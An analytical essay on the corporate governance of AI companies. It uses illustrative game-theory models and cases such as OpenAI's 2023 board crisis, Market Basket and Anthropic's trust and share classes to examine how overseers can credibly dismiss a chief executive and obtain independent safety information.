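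At p = 0.8 the executive expects to lose 8 by a breach that gains him 5, so he refrains. At p = 0.4 he knows the board would be foolish to act, so he ignores the threat. The middle row is the most useful for anyone designing an emergency power. In that row, an expected loss of 6 would restrain him, but he knows the board won't risk dismissing him when it would lose 30 from a reversal. Reducing the board's loss from a reversal makes the threat credible without making the punishment harsher.

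Detection matters just as much. If q falls to 0.25, the expected loss is at most 5 even if loyal staff and patient investors make a dismissal certain to hold, so the threat does not deter the executive.

### Why staff leave together

The value of p depends largely on what the employees do, and each employee's choice depends on what she expects the others to do. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models this as a coordination problem similar to a bank run. A firm hires several skilled people for a project and cannot easily replace them. They privately learn some news about the project's prospects, then simultaneously decide whether to stay or take an outside offer. Every departure makes the project less likely to succeed, which makes the remaining employees' shares and bonuses less valuable.

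Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher's pay is worth 100 to her if all her colleagues stay and 40 if they all leave. She would refuse an outside offer of 30 and accept one of 120 whatever the others did. With an offer of 70, she should stay if they stay and leave if they leave. Everyone staying is then a stable outcome, and so is everyone leaving, although in the second each researcher gets 70 instead of 100. Hoffmann and Vladimirov call the second outcome a worker run.

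This makes p hard to estimate. Two companies with identical contracts and identical outside offers could react to a dismissal in opposite ways, because their employees have different beliefs about one another. Anything that makes those beliefs visible can quickly change how employees react. The letter that OpenAI's staff signed showed each of them that she would not be leaving alone. Signing was also a smaller commitment than resigning, because staff could make their departure conditional on the board's refusal to give way, an option that workers in the model don't have. In the end hardly anyone had to leave.

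The evidence that resignations are contagious in ordinary firms is weaker than the theory might suggest. Hoffmann and Vladimirov cite an industry study of more than 10 million workers in which a first resignation from a team was associated with a 9 per cent higher probability of further ones, and the effect was two to three times as large in small teams. A bad manager could produce the same pattern by driving several people out. Neither figure approaches the near-unanimity at OpenAI, where there was a single dramatic event and a rival ready to hire.

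### Shares, job offers and suppliers

Unvested equity, which employees forfeit if they leave too early, affects p in two opposite ways. It ties their pay to a company that may be about to collapse, which encourages a run. But when a colleague forfeits her shares, everyone else's holding becomes a larger fraction of the company, which encourages them to stay. In an example from Hoffmann and Vladimirov, a firm has 100 shares outstanding and promises 50 more to each of two workers. If both stay, each owns 25 per cent. If one leaves, the other owns 33 per cent and comes out ahead as long as the departure reduces the firm's value by less than a quarter. After a mass departure from an AI company, a larger share would do little to compensate those who stayed, because the company would be worth very little.

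The value of fixed pay, by contrast, doesn't depend on who else stays. Hoffmann and Vladimirov imagine a firm that needs both Alice and Bob but can guarantee only one salary. If it guarantees Alice's, she stays whatever Bob does. Knowing this, Bob can safely accept pay that depends on the firm's success. Guaranteeing the pay of a few key people can therefore keep a larger group from leaving, provided the firm still has the cash to honour the guarantee.

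A pending share sale gives employees a different motive. If a dismissal puts the sale in doubt, employees who plan to sell want the dismissal reversed quickly, even if they don't intend to resign. This is true even when their shares have vested and they have no need to stay at the company to keep them. Their interest is strongest in the weeks before the sale closes.

Vladimirov (2021), in *Financing Skilled Labor*, finds in a theoretical model that competition for staff raises the risk that some departures will trigger others, and with it the cost of paying people in equity. In the model, competition also pushes firms towards paying in equity, because shares help to attract workers when a company's prospects are uncertain. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers and pay them heavily in shares, so they are probably more exposed to this risk than most firms.

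A rival that offers to hire the whole staff, as Microsoft did in 2023, is more dangerous than many separate recruiters. *Worker Runs* assumes that an outside job is worth the same however many colleagues take one. But if a team can move together and resume its work, leaving becomes more attractive with each person who joins. The offer also reduces D, the executive's loss from dismissal. In the earlier example with p = 0.8, halving D to 10 cuts his expected loss from 8 to 4, which makes a breach worth 5 worthwhile for him again.

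Suppliers and investors can cause a run without hiring anyone. A researcher who expects a cloud company to cut off computing power has less reason to stay, because the value of her shares depends on models the company could no longer train. The cloud company has less reason to keep supplying a firm whose researchers are leaving. An investor who delays a payment may set off the same sequence. Overseers therefore need to know what the staff, the main supplier and the largest investors would do.

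### One chief executive, dismissed twice

Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, dismissed the same chief executive in 2014 and again in 2025, with opposite results. The first time, a board controlled by Arthur T. Demoulas's cousin fired him, according to CBS News' *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas*. Workers sent a letter with a deadline for rehiring him, according to WBUR's *Market Basket workers support Demoulas* (2014). Thousands of employees walked out and customers stayed away. Suppliers joined the boycott, according to *Market Basket fires President and CEO Arthur T. Demoulas* in The Produce News, a trade paper. After six weeks, he and his three sisters took control of the company.

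By 2025 Arthur T. Demoulas's sisters controlled Market Basket's board and had fallen out with him over its right to oversee him. In May the directors put him on paid leave because they suspected he was planning another stoppage, and they had a law firm investigate. They dismissed him in September, after mediation failed, and made the chief financial officer interim head. The company also dismissed several executives loyal to him and barred two of them from its property, according to Boston 25 News' *Longtime Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas’ ousting was valid, judge rules*. Boston 25 News found that the public reaction bore little resemblance to that of 2014. In April 2026 a Delaware judge, J. Travis Laster, upheld the dismissal and accepted that the directors had genuinely feared another walkout.

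The suspension probably helped, because it gave the board more than three months to see how staff and customers would react before it made the decision permanent, and it let a replacement settle in. Other things had also changed. NHPR's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* (2026) reports that the sisters own 60 per cent of the company and their brother 28 per cent. The board also insisted that the company was not for sale. A boycott could therefore no longer end in a buyout unless the sisters agreed to sell. Protests are also hard to repeat. Thomas Kochan, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, told GBH in *Firing of Market Basket CEO worries loyal customers* (2025) that he would be "very surprised" to see another on that scale.

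The comparison has limits for AI companies. The people behind Market Basket's board had a controlling financial stake, which disinterested overseers lack by definition, and no competitor was offering to hire the entire workforce. But the case shows that p can change a great deal at one company, even for the same executive.

### When the only sanction is the most severe

Regulators with drastic powers have long faced a similar problem. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes agencies whose only effective sanction is to withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so extreme that it is politically impossible for all but the worst offences, so the station's owners can ignore most threats. A harsher maximum penalty may therefore lead to less enforcement. The book compares such an agency to a country with nuclear weapons but no conventional forces.

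Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator begins with persuasion and moves up only if the firm refuses to comply. In one example, the sanctions rise from a warning letter to civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its revocation. The regulator relents when the firm starts to cooperate, a strategy that game theorists call tit for tat. Ayres and Braithwaite want the top of the pyramid to be severe, because they expect firms to settle early when they know how far the regulator can go, but they reject relying on the severe sanction alone. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, an earlier paper by Braithwaite, also treats the hierarchy of lesser sanctions as a crucial part of the design.

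In the model, a lesser sanction has a lower C. Suppose a formal reprimand is worth 4 to the board if it holds and −1 if it is reversed. The board then needs only a 20 per cent chance of success to justify issuing one. If the executive loses 6 from a reprimand that holds, and he puts the chance of detection at 0.5 and the chance that the reprimand holds at 0.9, his expected loss is 2.7. That would deter a breach worth 2 to him but not the earlier one worth 5, so the board would still need a credible way to escalate.

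The evidence for the theory is mixed. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a study of 96 Australian regulators, which identified a group with enormous powers that they almost never used. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* web page lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence, but his reputation is tied to the answer. Government regulators can also turn to the courts when a firm resists, whereas a company's overseers have little recourse if the staff walk out.

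Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, describe a government department that deployed its staff too inflexibly to adjust its inspections, and ask what the pyramid of escalating sanctions offers a regulator in that position. Overseers who never see the test results have the same difficulty, because they cannot escalate sanctions for a breach they don't know about.

Another objection is that a harsh sanction can turn bystanders against whoever uses it. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* examines how civil society responds to enforcement, including whether people keep their moral support for the law and the authority behind it. In a company, the bystanders are employees, who may judge a dismissal unfair even if the overseers escalated correctly. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* goes further and rejects the idea that a severe final sanction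 always helps. Its evidence is that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and that a violent wing makes a nonviolent movement less effective, though armed conflict is very different from company law.

The pyramid also depends on time and repeated dealings between the regulator and the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that persuasion fails when a purely profit-seeking firm deals with the regulator only once. Tit for tat limits the damage by punishing the first offence promptly, but this helps little if the first offence is the release of a dangerous model. Overseers with nine days before a launch may have to skip the lower steps.

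### Reputation, motive and mistakes

The model treats a dismissal as a single event, but a failed one affects later disputes. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency with a drastic, rarely used power is vulnerable to defeat the first time it tries to use it. They also describe British water pollution inspectors who could threaten only small fines and so cultivated the impression that prosecution would be relentless and humiliating. Overseers who have never dismissed anyone can benefit from similar uncertainty. After a public reversal, executives, staff and the next board will all put p lower. A board that expects many more disputes might therefore reasonably act even when the odds are below the threshold, if giving way would invite further breaches. It might also reasonably hold back when the odds are above the threshold, to avoid exposing its weakness.

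Not all executives are as calculating as the one in the model. In interviews and observation at nursing homes, mines and drug companies, Braithwaite found managers who met costly standards even when they faced almost no legal risk. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that treating such people as likely offenders can destroy their goodwill. Overseers who threaten dismissal too readily may therefore make the chief executive less honest, which would lower q because he controls much of what they learn.

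The most serious omission is the possibility that the overseers are wrong. Suppose that dismissing a guilty executive is still worth 10, while dismissing an innocent one does harm of 20. If the board is 90 per cent sure of its evidence, a dismissal that holds is worth 7 on average and the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.81, so the board that was ready to act at p = 0.8 should now hold back. If the board is only 70 per cent sure, the average value falls to 1 and the threshold rises to about 0.97, which hardly any dismissal could meet.

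## How can disinterested overseers know enough to act?

Overseers who are only 70 per cent sure of their evidence can rarely justify a dismissal, and the person they may have to dismiss controls much of the evidence that could make them surer. He may hand it over because a rule requires it, or because he wants something in return, such as advice. Economists have mostly studied the second motive, and their main result is a problem for disinterested overseers because it implies that he may tell a stricter board less.

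### The friendly-boards model

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. He likes advice because it improves his decisions and leaves him in charge, but he dislikes monitoring, which in the model means the board takes over a decision and chooses a project he didn't want. The directors need his information for both jobs, because they have time to investigate only one set of options and their work is useless unless they know which set matters.

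Informed directors also have more reason to take over, because they can choose well. The chief executive therefore shares what he knows only if

A ≥ r × (K − V).

Here A is what better advice is worth to him, and r is how much informing the board raises the chance that it takes control. K is the value he puts on keeping control. V is what he gains from the directors being informed if the board takes over and makes the decision.

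Suppose that A is 3 and K − V is 20. With a lenient board, sharing raises his chance of losing control by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 2, so he shares. With a strict board, the increase is 20 points and the expected loss is 4, so he keeps quiet. He abruptly stops sharing anything once r passes 0.15, so the strict board monitors him with less information than the lenient one.

Shareholders may do best with a "friendly" board, one that finds it harder to overrule the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira show that when outside directors have little chance of learning the facts on their own, shareholders always want a board the chief executive will talk to, even if it is somewhat less independent. Most overseers of AI companies are probably in the same position as those directors.

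Another solution is to have separate boards advise and supervise, as Germany does with its management and supervisory boards. In the model, the chief executive tells the advising board everything because it cannot overrule him, so the supervisory board can be fully independent without making the advice worse. But unless he cares little about control, he tells the supervisors nothing, and they know only what they discover themselves. A trust or safety committee that gives him no useful advice is in much the same position, so it needs its own sources of information.

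The model also does not rule out forcing a company to disclose its safety results. Adams and Ferreira assume that a board cannot profitably punish a chief executive for concealment, partly because part-time directors may not know what to ask for. This assumption is reasonable for business strategy but weaker for safety tests, because a company can list its tests in advance and require the test team to send every result to the overseers, even if the chief executive objects. The chief executive could still influence which tests go on the list.

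### When the chief executive asks an AI instead

The working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025, revised August 2026) models a chief executive who can seek advice from her board or from an AI system. She finds a possible deal and cannot tell whether it is any good. The directors could probably tell her, but asking them reveals that she could not judge it herself, and a tough board will replace her. The AI system gives worse advice, but she can consult it privately and at almost no cost.

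She asks the board only if its better advice is worth the risk to her job. The highest chance of facing a tough board that she will accept is

(board's success rate − AI's success rate) × her bonus ÷ the value of keeping her job.

Ferreira and Li illustrate this with a board that solves 60 per cent of such problems, a bonus of 0.04 and a job worth 0.048. Without AI, the limit is 0.5. If an AI system can solve 20 per cent of the problems the chief executive cannot solve, the best bonus falls to about 0.033 and the limit to about 0.28. To keep her talking to the board, shareholders have to choose a much friendlier one, which will more often keep a chief executive it ought to replace. If the AI system were better than the board, she would stop asking the board altogether.

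Giving the directors their own AI tools reduces the effect, but reverses it only if the tools help directors much more than they help the chief executive. That is hard to imagine at a company whose managers build the tools.

Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people largely stopped admitting ignorance once an AI answer was available, and answered more questions but were right less often. This suggests that some executives may stop noticing that they need the board, though the experiments are not evidence about boards. Neither model deals with an executive who doesn't want advice, such as the chief executive who hid the water-utility result knowing what it meant.

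### Evidence from real boards

Adams and Ferreira concede that economists would find it hard to test how much executives tell their boards. For *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (2009), Adams surveyed all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of Swedish listed companies in 2005 and received 628 replies. Directors who often gave the chief executive advice felt better informed and more active in discussions. Those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they participated less. Directors who were friends with the chief executive saw their role as more advisory.

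These answers fit the theory, but they measure perceptions at one moment. Executives may confide in directors who advise them, or seek advice from directors who already know a lot. On average, the directors also agreed that management gave them enough information, but directors whom management had misled would have agreed too.

Adams also describes two studies of company performance. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found that performance worsened when outside directors joined the boards of businesses that outsiders find hard to understand. Schmidt found that takeovers earned higher returns when directors had social ties to the chief executive, provided the company strongly needed advice. Both results are consistent with the idea that strangers on a board learn less. But neither study measured safety, so they don't show whether an overseer with such ties would be more likely to hear about a failed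 safeguard.

The models therefore suggest that overseers will miss information if they depend on the chief executive's goodwill. But they are a poor reason to make overseers friendlier, because a friendly overseer might learn of the danger and decline to act on it.

### Five ways around the chief executive

Overseers can connect themselves to the company through other people, each of whom knows different things and is open to different pressures.

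| Source | What overseers can learn | Who can block it | Risk to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives on the board | Daily events, and what colleagues really think | The chief executive, who controls their careers | They own shares and may want his job |
| Expert staff and separate counsel | Errors and gaps in what executives submit | Whoever controls their budget and access | They may hope for later work at the company |
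| Heads of safety and audit who report directly | Failed tests, exceptions and skipped reviews | The chief executive, if he sets their pay or edits their reports | They must also defend their own departments |
| Protected staff disclosures | Concealment, and problems nobody planned to measure | Managers who punish contact or invoke confidentiality | Overseers may come to rely on one faction |
| Evaluators inside the company | Results that outsiders have checked themselves | The company, through scope, access and redactions | The company chooses them and may pay them |

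An executive director knows more about the company than the other directors do. At OpenAI, Sutskever supplied most of the outside directors' case, but he held billions of dollars in shares and much of his evidence was second-hand. The friendly-boards model also suggests that if the chief executive knows a colleague passes everything to the overseers, he will treat that colleague as one of them and stop confiding in him.

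Expert staff ease the shortage of time that makes directors so dependent in the model. In 2025 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see internal documents, send the company written questions and interview key employees for a review of one of its risk reports. After examining a later report, METR (2026) publicly concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other criticisms, METR thought a staff survey about the use of Anthropic's models was too small and too coarsely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Busy overseers without technical staff might well have read the report's conclusion without checking the evidence for it.

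The overseers also need their own lawyer, because a company's general counsel usually reports to the chief executive and can hardly advise them in secret on how to dismiss him.

Company audits offer a precedent for direct reporting. Adams and Ferreira compare an audit committee to a supervisory board and conclude that it should be fully independent. They also cite DeFond, Hann and Hu, who found that share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts to the committee, but not when they appointed other financial experts. By analogy, a safety committee needs a member who can judge a safety test, and having chaired a bank is not enough.

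The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' accounts. A head of safety could likewise sign a quarterly list of the tests her team ran, those that failed and those it skipped, and send it to the overseers without showing the chief executive first. This works only if the chief executive cannot dismiss her or cut her pay without the overseers' consent.

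### Staff who speak up

Scheduled reports cover only the questions somebody thought to ask. For anything else, overseers depend on employees like the engineer in the opening example, who have more to lose than the overseers.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter arguing that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change that, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. One of them, Jacob Hilton, wrote that OpenAI's agreements had threatened staff with losing vested shares if the company fired them for cause, which included breaching confidentiality. By then, OpenAI had stopped making departing employees choose between keeping their vested shares and remaining free to criticise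 it. The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, according to Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees*.

OpenAI's hotline, opened that year, meets part of that demand. But in autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI accused them of passing on sensitive information, some of it to an outside evaluation group, without following company procedures. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board that they had acted within their duties. The company denies that it fires people for raising concerns.

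CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He is a party to the dispute, and OpenAI may have had a good case against all three. Even so, an engineer who reads about the affair will struggle to tell which conversations are safe. She needs to know beforehand whom she may call and what documents she may show them, and the overseers need the right to review any dismissal that follows.

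### Evaluators inside the company

The newest channel is embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company for weeks or months. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring them in and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. Each agreed to engage an independent external auditor or evaluator and to have a board committee oversee the controls.

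On 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals. Under one proposal, employees would have watched the evaluators at work, which would also have let the company see whom they talked to. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports.

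Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. On 15 October it announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

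METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Organisations on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's permission to publish.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thought the comparison worked against the company. He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

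OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Each organisation has its own assignment. For example, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

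Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo may say publicly what it could not examine. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The restrictions on talking to staff are more serious. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI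 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes these terms and concludes that the agreements are welcome but fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. The only person who knows that a result is missing may be an employee OpenAI has not approved, and she cannot discuss anything of substance with Apollo's team unless the team involves OpenAI first.

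By late November 2026, Anthropic had given one organisation something close to the promised access, and OpenAI had begun a narrower pilot, which it also presented as part of its commitments under the accord. These agreements concern the auditor, so they are not evidence either way about the accord's board committee.

The largest gap for an emergency power is in communication between the evaluators and the overseers. CNBC reported in October that the companies had not settled whom the evaluators would report to. A public report after four months may improve the company's habits, but it comes too late for overseers who have nine days to act. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors has some notice rights, but a notice contains only what the company puts in it. Evaluators should therefore have a duty to alert the overseers privately as soon as they find a serious danger or are obstructed,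 before anyone negotiates redactions.

### Money, terms and friendships

An overseer who owns no shares can still depend on the company for income. Suppose she earns $150,000 at a university and $300,000 from her seat. If the chief executive's allies decide whether to reappoint her, opposing him could cost her two-thirds of her income. A modest fee set in advance by an outside body would reduce that pressure, but it might attract people with too little time for the job.

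A single fixed term removes the worry about reappointment, but its length matters. An overseer who leaves after two years has barely learned who is reliable, while one who stays for ten may no longer be independent of the company. Ferreira and Li treat friendliness as a by-product of working together, and suggest that chief executives may also cultivate it deliberately to protect themselves.

The way overseers are chosen can compromise them before they start. Adams and Ferreira expect that a chief executive who helps nominate directors will favour people who share his interests. They suggest limiting his role in nominations when boards are under pressure to be independent. Overseers who choose their own successors avoid the chief executive's influence, but may keep choosing people who think as they do.

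Friendships are the hardest ties to regulate. Adams notes that formal definitions of independence miss social ties, and gives the example of a director and a chief executive who are friends because they both love food and wine. A conflict-of-interest form would not catch a friendship like that. A company could at least ask its overseers to declare close friendships with executives, and have the other overseers decide whether a friend may vote on an executive's dismissal.

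The same problems affect evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as Reuters points out. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a company should assess it. Accenture may do the job honestly, but a harsh report could put a much larger contract at risk.

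### How much a warning proves

When emergencies are rare, even an honest warning from a well-placed source is usually a false alarm. Suppose a real emergency occurs in 2 per cent of quarters, and a warning system catches 90 per cent of emergencies but also sounds in 10 per cent of the other quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, the system would catch 18 of the 20 emergencies and give false alarms in 98 of the other 980 quarters. Only 18 of its 116 warnings, or about 16 per cent, would be real.

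Making the system sensitive enough to catch every emergency would raise the share of warnings that are real to only 17 per cent. Halving the rate of false alarms would raise it to 27 per cent. The best remedy is a second check by people who don't rely on the first source. The table assumes that each extra check is as accurate as the original warning and that its errors are independent. The last column uses the earlier values of 10 for dismissing a guilty executive and −20 for dismissing an innocent one, and makes the generous assumption that every real emergency proves guilt.

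| Stage | Real emergencies still flagged | False alarms still flagged | Chance that the danger is real | Average value of a dismissal that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 18 | 98 | 16% | −15.3 |
| One check agrees | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% | −1.3 |
| Two checks agree | 14.6 | 1.0 | 94% | 8.1 |

After a single warning, a dismissal would do far more harm than good even if nobody resisted it. It becomes worthwhile only after two checks, and even then, if a reversal would mean a loss of 30, the board would need about a 79 per cent chance of making the dismissal hold. By contrast, a short halt to the release can be worthwhile after the first warning. If it causes a loss of 1 and prevents a harm of 10 when the danger is real, it prevents an average harm of 1.6.

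The halt also matters because every check misses some real emergencies. Requiring two positive checks misses more than a quarter of the original 20, so one negative check should not automatically end the inquiry. The checks also have to be actually independent. Interviewing five people who all heard the story from the same colleague is closer to one check than to five, and Sutskever's memo had the same weakness.

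A danger can also be real without the chief executive having hidden it, so the overseers have to establish separately what he knew and what he told them. In the opening example, one evaluator could repeat the water-utility test while the overseers' lawyer compared the original result with the board's papers. Both could probably finish within nine days, and if the warning proved false, the company would have lost a few days of sales and nobody would have lost a job. Executives and engineers who expect that response also have less reason to hide the next bad result.

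## Could Anthropic's trust remove its chief executive?

According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's prospectus describes no direct power for its trustees to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They can, however, elect and remove directors, and the board can dismiss him. Even if a second evaluator had confirmed the water-utility result, the trustees would still have needed a majority of the board to agree to his dismissal.

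Until autumn 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could fill four of the board's seven seats by itself, a majority. Anthropic rewrote its rules for its public share sale that November. The trust can now probably fill only three seats without the founders' agreement, so dismissing the chief executive would need a fourth vote from a director the founders had elected or approved.

Splitting the power to remove the chief executive between trustees and directors has advantages. Trustees who own nothing in the company can choose directors without having to run it themselves, and directors have the advisers and legal protection that a dismissal requires. But the trustees cannot order the directors to vote on a dismissal, only replace a reluctant director with a more willing one. Anthropic calls the trustees financially disinterested, but the directors they elect may own shares.

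### The plan of 2023

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it announced the trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company added the trust because it didn't think that status alone was enough for the problems it expected advanced AI to cause.

Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe a five-member board to which the trust would elect one director at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising targets. A single trust-elected director would have needed two more votes to dismiss the chief executive, while three could have done so alone.

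Anthropic chose the first trustees, and serving trustees have chosen their successors since. They must consult the directors and the chief executive about each appointment, so he can object to a candidate beforehand, but he has no veto. The five voting trustees serve one-year terms so that they regularly reconsider whether each colleague should stay. A trustee who presses for an unpopular dismissal may therefore soon need the votes of annoyed colleagues to keep her seat.

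The trustees have a broad right to request information and resources from the company, though this helps only if they know what to ask for. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid work clearly out of proportion to its usefulness. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions.

Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the trust's powers:

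- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers call the last route a "failsafe". The required supermajority was to rise over time, as the company gained experience with the trust and its technology grew more powerful. The lawyers gave no percentages, so their account doesn't show how many investors would have had to join the founders to overrule the trustees in any given year.

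The company can also sue the trustees to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Such a suit would probably fail if the plaintiffs' only complaint was that they disliked a director. It could still slow the trustees down, especially if the chief executive they wanted to remove was directing the company's lawyers.

### Seven seats and a casting vote

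By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic had amended a few weeks earlier. Common shareholders elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Preferred shareholders, mostly investors, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected directors to the other four seats, three of which were held by Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps had left the fourth in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trustees had not replaced him.

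With six directors, the board could tie. If it did, the chief executive had a casting vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. A motion to dismiss him would be a clear conflict, so he could hardly have used the casting vote to keep his job.

The certificate contained no way for other shareholders to overrule the trust. It allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. loops inferred that the stockholders' failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The certificate also referred to a Voting Agreement, another unpublished document, to which the trust seemed to be a party. That agreement could have bound the trustees to appoint certain people, which would have left them with less control over their four seats than they appeared to have.

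Advance notice covered actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the company's shares. Those examples do not show that trustees would hear about an ordinary product launch. Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal went further, writing that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. His article appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if the trustees block a decision by having their directors vote against it. A veto held by the trust itself would be a different and much faster power, and nothing in loops's reading of the certificate suggests that it has one.

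### What the share offering changed

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public offering, on 26 October. The prospectus describes five classes of stock, of which the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
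| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for all other board seats | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

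The largest change is the founders' Class F share, which gives them a permanent majority on anything that goes to a general vote, even though they own a minority of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent. The holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares for all seven founders, or roughly a tenth of the company when employees' options and unvested shares are included.

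Each founder still in Founder LLC, the founders' company, has one vote on how to use that share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can therefore direct it. If no majority agrees, the share is voted in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

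Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, kept this outline with a small change. Anthropic would now authorise the employees' class immediately before the offering's completion rather than upon it.

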